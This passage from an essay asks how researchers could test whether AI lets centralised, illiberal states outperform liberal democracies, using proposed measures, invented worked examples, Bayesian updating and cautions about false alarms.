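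Even someone who thinks liberal democracy is the best system so far should hesitate to make it permanent. If reformers in 1850 had made the freest constitution of their time permanent, women would still have no vote. The American constitution of 1787 did something similar when it prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any amendment to change this sooner. Powerful AI could enforce such a rule for much longer than twenty years.

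But leaving everything open to change is also risky, because an elected majority could abolish elections. Germany's constitution of 1949, written after Hitler had used legal powers to destroy a democracy, forbids any amendment that abolishes its basic democratic principles or its protection of human dignity. Later generations can still change the voting system, the powers of the courts and much else. This ban is easier to defend than the slave-trade clause, because it mostly protects people's ability to correct their mistakes. It could still be a mistake if the best attainable system were not democratic, but people who had kept free speech and the vote would be much more able to discover that than people who had given them up.

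## What would show that the match has broken?

People who keep free speech and the vote can go on checking whether their institutions still make a society strong, provided they know what to look for. If AI has broken the match, four things should be true:

- Centralised systems outperform comparable liberal ones.
- They stay ahead after researchers allow for size, natural resources and *catch-up growth*, the fast growth open to poorer countries that can copy richer ones.
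- Their lead is larger where people use AI more.
- The lead extends to innovation and to correcting mistakes, as well as to suppressing opponents.

A lasting lead for illiberal states would be bad news for liberals whatever caused it, but it would suggest that AI was the cause only if the lead grew with the use of AI. A government that had improved only at finding dissidents would be harder to overthrow, but no better at competing with liberal states.

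| Claim | What to measure | Possible data | Result in favour | Result against | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised systems outperform | Output per hour worked | National accounts, checked against trading partners' records | Centralised countries pull ahead of liberal ones that started level | Liberal countries keep up or lead | False official figures |
| Size, resources and catching up don't explain the lead | Growth left over after subtracting the effect of extra capital and labour | Productivity databases and surveys of firms | The lead continues once the country is rich | The lead fades as the country gets richer | Copying from the leaders |
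| AI increases the lead | Change in the lead in industries that use a lot of AI, compared with those that use little | AI companies' usage records and surveys of firms | The lead grows mainly where AI use is heavy | It grows equally everywhere | Subsidies for the same industries |
| The lead includes innovation | New medicines, products and methods that other countries adopt | Foreign drug approvals, exports and citations | Centralised countries originate more of them | They mostly improve on other countries' work | Ideas borrowed from free countries |
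| The lead includes correcting mistakes | Time from the first sign of a failure to a change of policy | Satellites, death registers and other outside records | Centralised governments change course sooner | They change later, or never | A free press exposes more failures |

Researchers would have to define "centralised" before collecting data. Because countries like China combine one-party rule with competing companies, they need separate measures of how far a government directs the economy and how freely people can remove it. Researchers should also classify each country at the start, because experts who know that a country is thriving may judge its government more kindly.

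### Figures that are hard to fake

Growth figures are the most obvious evidence, but they are among the easiest to falsify. Martínez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates* (2022), the night-lights study that found autocracies overstating their growth, also suggests which figures to trust. In an interview published by the Harris School of Public Policy, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he explained that the exaggeration is mostly in public investment and government consumption, which no outsider can check. Autocracies tend not to inflate their trade figures, because their trading partners keep records too. If Bracken claims to have sold £10 billion of machines to Aster, Aster's customs records will show whether it did. Exports are therefore a useful indicator, although they leave out what a country makes for itself, which is most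 of a large country's output.

Night lights are a weaker check on the effects of AI. In *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, Gibson, Kim and Li (2024) studied counties in China and the United States and districts in Indonesia. They found that the link between light and output varied with the size of the area, the period and the satellite. The satellites they used observe the Earth at about 1.30 or 3 in the morning, long after most evening shopping has ended. Changes in output show up mainly as newly lit land, not as brighter lights, so software that doubled an insurance company's output might not add any lit land. In the United States, total light has been falling while the economy grows.

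Better information can also make a government's record look worse. In a 2022 study, the economist Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that when Chinese cities installed automatic air pollution monitors, reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35 per cent, which suggests that local officials had been understating them. AI audits could have a similar effect on output figures. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) reports that Chinese prefectures tend to claim more output than national figures and night lights imply. If audits removed this exaggeration, the prefectures that used the most AI might appear to grow slowest even as the government became better informed.

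Even honest figures need adjusting for investment. Suppose Bracken's output grows by 7 per cent a year and Aster's by 3 per cent. Bracken's stock of machines and buildings grows by 12 per cent a year and its hours worked by 1 per cent, while the figures for Aster are 3 and 0.5 per cent. Economists weight the two by their shares of national income, say 40 per cent for capital and 60 per cent for labour:

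- Bracken: 7 − (0.4 × 12) − (0.6 × 1) = 1.6
- Aster: 3 − (0.4 × 3) − (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.5

The remainder is *productivity growth*, the part of growth that extra machines and hours don't explain. By this measure, Bracken's 4-point lead shrinks to 0.1, because nearly all of it came from building more, which also drove Soviet growth for a while. Aster still has a reason to worry in the meantime, since a larger economy can pay for a larger army however it grew. Some of Bracken's 1.6% productivity growth may come from copying, so a fairer comparison would be with liberal countries when they were equally far behind the leader.

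Effectiveness also depends on *state capacity*, a government's ability to carry out what it decides. In a 2014 study, the economist Alberto Chong and colleagues mailed letters to made-up business addresses in 159 countries, all of which had agreed to return such letters, and recorded how many came back and how quickly. Because the researchers tracked the letters themselves, governments could not improve their scores by changing what they reported. Returning letters is a small part of governing, but researchers could extend the method to tasks that AI might speed up, such as answering permit applications.

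### Counting inventions and mistakes

Researchers do not agree on whether free countries were more inventive before AI. One study that von Knebel reviews covered 132 countries over 37 years and found that autocracies generally innovated less, but two others found no link. This disagreement will make it hard to show that free countries have lost a lead. Governments can also inflate patent counts by paying people to file patents, so it is better to count the inventions that foreigners choose to use.

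Mistakes are even harder to compare. Suppose Aster and Bracken each build ten faulty bridges, and newspapers report nine of Aster's but only two of Bracken's. A researcher who relied on the press would conclude that Bracken's engineers were far more careful. It is safer to start with failures that outsiders can detect, such as pollution or an unexplained rise in deaths, and measure how long each government takes to respond.

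Evidence for centralised control might look like what happened with China's pollution monitors. Without relying on a free press, the national government used them to obtain facts that local officials had hidden, and the air in Chinese cities became much cleaner over the following years. But the monitors were sensors rather than AI, and the government already wanted cleaner air. A harder test would be a failed policy that the leader himself had championed.

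### Four hundred shops

To test their predictions about firms, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose checking whether companies that adopt AI move decisions towards headquarters. They also propose checking whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated, or leave local managers less to decide. Researchers could put Bloom and colleagues' questions about managers' authority to the same managers before their company adopts AI and again two years later.

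Researchers would also have to record what the AI does. Bloom and colleagues criticised earlier studies for treating all computers as one technology. A study of "AI adoption" could make the same mistake if it didn't distinguish a tool that advises a café manager from one that reports on her.

Both tests concern where decisions are made, not whether they are any good. An experiment could measure both. Suppose a chain randomly divides 400 shops into four equal groups, with these invented results for average yearly profit:

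| | Manager decides | Head office decides |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | £50,000 | £46,000 |
| With AI | £55,000 | £58,000 |

AI helps both kinds of shop, but it turns head office's £4,000 disadvantage into a £3,000 advantage. That £7,000 change is the evidence that AI favours centralisation. If AI had raised profits by £5,000 in every shop, it would have made the company richer without favouring either arrangement. The first result would not show that a ministry could run a country, but it would be much better evidence about the mechanism than a count of large firms.

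Without random assignment, we can easily credit AI with effects that have other causes. *How Organizations Use AI* found that American listed companies with OpenAI's business product were larger and more valuable than others, and spent relatively more on research, so they might have pulled ahead anyway. Simply dividing companies into users and non-users is also misleading, because the amount of text the product generated rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among companies that already had it at the start.

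It is also unclear who uses AI most. In these records, early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, whereas in Makridis's surveys, frequent use was most common among leaders. These findings can both be true, because the records measure how much active users use AI, while the surveys measure how many people use it often. Neither source measures who makes the final decisions.

Company structure is just as easy to misread. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, found that American start-ups built around AI were 25 per cent smaller than others of the same age and industry and had flatter hierarchies, with a roughly 15 per cent lower share of managers. Engineers at the AI start-ups may decide more for themselves, or the founder may decide everything and use AI instead of middle managers. Sam Altman of OpenAI has predicted a one-person, billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson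 and Hitzig present this as a sign of centralisation, but Goldfarb thinks it could equally represent radical decentralisation.

### From 20 per cent to 33 per cent

A single finding will rarely settle the matter, but we can work out how far it should change someone's mind. In an invented example, an economist thinks, before seeing the evidence, that there is a 20 per cent chance the match has broken (her *prior*). She then learns that centralised countries have outgrown comparable liberal ones for five years in industries that use a lot of AI. She thinks there was a 50 per cent chance of this if the match has broken, and 25 per cent if it hasn't.

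Imagine 100 worlds that fit her initial beliefs. The match has broken in 20 of them, and 10 of those show the five-year lead. It still holds in the other 80, and 20 of those also show the lead. So the match has broken in 10 of the 30 worlds that look like hers:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.33

Her new probability, or *posterior*, is 33 per cent. She should take the possibility more seriously but still think that the match probably holds. Another independent finding of the same strength would raise her probability to 50 per cent. A second study based on the same official figures would add much less, because if those figures are false, both findings could be wrong. If she had looked for the lead and not found it, her probability should have fallen to about 14 per cent.

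The result depends on her prior, which is a judgement. A colleague who started at 50 per cent would end at 67 per cent. The two of them could still agree that the finding was twice as likely if the match had broken, or argue about that number instead of about their general outlook.

### Successes that prove little

An autocracy's survival is weak evidence because most autocracies survive from one year to the next anyway. Suppose the chance that a particular regime lasts another five years is 95 per cent if the match has broken and 90 per cent if it hasn't. Its survival would raise the economist's probability that the match has broken only from 20 to 21 per cent.

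One country's rapid growth is more striking, but people tend to notice it only after it has happened. If 50 autocracies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a ten-year boom for reasons unrelated to AI, the chance of at least one boom would be 92 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the fastest-growing autocracy would nearly always find a boom, even though AI had not caused it. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the countries in advance and counting the failures too.

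A rising share for large firms is also ambiguous. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the ten largest American companies make up about 38 per cent of the stock market's value, double their share in 2010. But share prices partly reflect investors' expectations, and the figure excludes unlisted companies. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that after the release of ChatGPT, American venture capital moved towards smaller and more frequent investments, which increased the number of new firms. The largest companies' share can therefore rise while the number of independent decision-makers grows.

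Democratic decline can happen without any gain in effectiveness. If Aster's president closed the courts and the economy grew no faster, its citizens would have lost something valuable, but that would not be evidence that countries do better without courts. If investors then left and growth fell, that would be evidence for the match. Liberal countries might also fall behind because of their own bad policies, such as making it nearly impossible to build houses. Centralised countries could then take the lead without having improved, and liberal countries might regain it by changing those policies.

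### Hospitals and automated farms

If centralised systems did pull ahead, it would matter whether AI had helped them use knowledge better or had stopped them needing their people. The two explanations predict different results in industries where AI has had only one of these effects.

In a hospital network, AI might send every patient's details to a central office while nurses still do the work. On automated farms, machines might do all the work while each owner's AI makes its own decisions.

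| | Hospitals that still need nurses | Farms that don't need workers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge account | Central direction gains ground | Central direction gains nothing |
| Dependence account | Free countries keep any advantage they get from willing staff | That advantage disappears |

Government budgets would provide another test. According to the dependence account, rulers who needed fewer workers and soldiers would spend less on schools and clinics and make fewer political concessions, even if competing companies still ran the economy. If this happened in countries where state-directed industries still lagged behind private ones, it would favour the dependence account. If state-directed industries overtook private ones in countries whose rulers still bargained with their workers, that would favour the knowledge account.

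Established rights can outlast the need for them, as in Norway, so results may not come quickly. The success of facial recognition would not distinguish between the two accounts either, because it both gives rulers more information about their people and lets them manage with fewer police.

### Too late or too early

Small differences in growth take a long time to detect. Suppose centralised countries grow 1 percentage point faster than liberal ones, but recessions, harvests and other events typically move the yearly gap up or down by 3 points. The average over *n* years then has a typical error of 3/√*n*. A common rule is to wait until an effect is twice its typical error, which would take 36 years. If the two groups started at the same size and grew at 3 and 2 per cent, the faster economies would by then be 42 per cent larger. A 2-point gap would take nine years to detect. Comparing more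 countries would shorten the wait, but by less than if their growth rates were independent, because one global recession affects many of them at once.

Early results could also mislead. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that in large American companies that had built AI deeply into their work, profitability followed a "J-curve", falling before it rose, and that AI had little effect on productivity. A country that reorganised its ministries around AI might similarly do worse for several years before it pulled ahead.

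Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that centralisation may not rise steadily, because local decisions can work better in turbulent periods. This is reasonable, but it would let supporters of the theory explain away almost any disappointing result. Supporters could make the theory easier to test by saying in advance what they expect to find and by when.

Institutions may change long before researchers reach a firm conclusion. Voters who support elections for the sake of prosperity might abandon them after a few bad years, and governments might copy a rival they merely believed to be stronger. If every liberal country centralised, researchers would have none left for comparison, and nobody could find out whether the change had been necessary.

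Acting early is also risky, because a false alarm can cause the change people fear. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. A similar alarm about AI might persuade Aster's parliament to give one ministry control of the country's data and computers. The ministry and the companies that sold it the software would both gain from the alarm, so neither should judge whether it was justified.

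How much evidence people need depends on what they propose to do. At a probability of 33 per cent, a measure that would fully prevent some harm is worth taking if the harm is more than three times as bad as the measure's drawbacks. Better statistics and experiments in firms would easily meet that test, and Aster could stop paying for them if the worry faded. Suspending elections would do much of the harm it was meant to prevent, and if the alarm turned out to be false, voters could no longer remove the people who had raised it.
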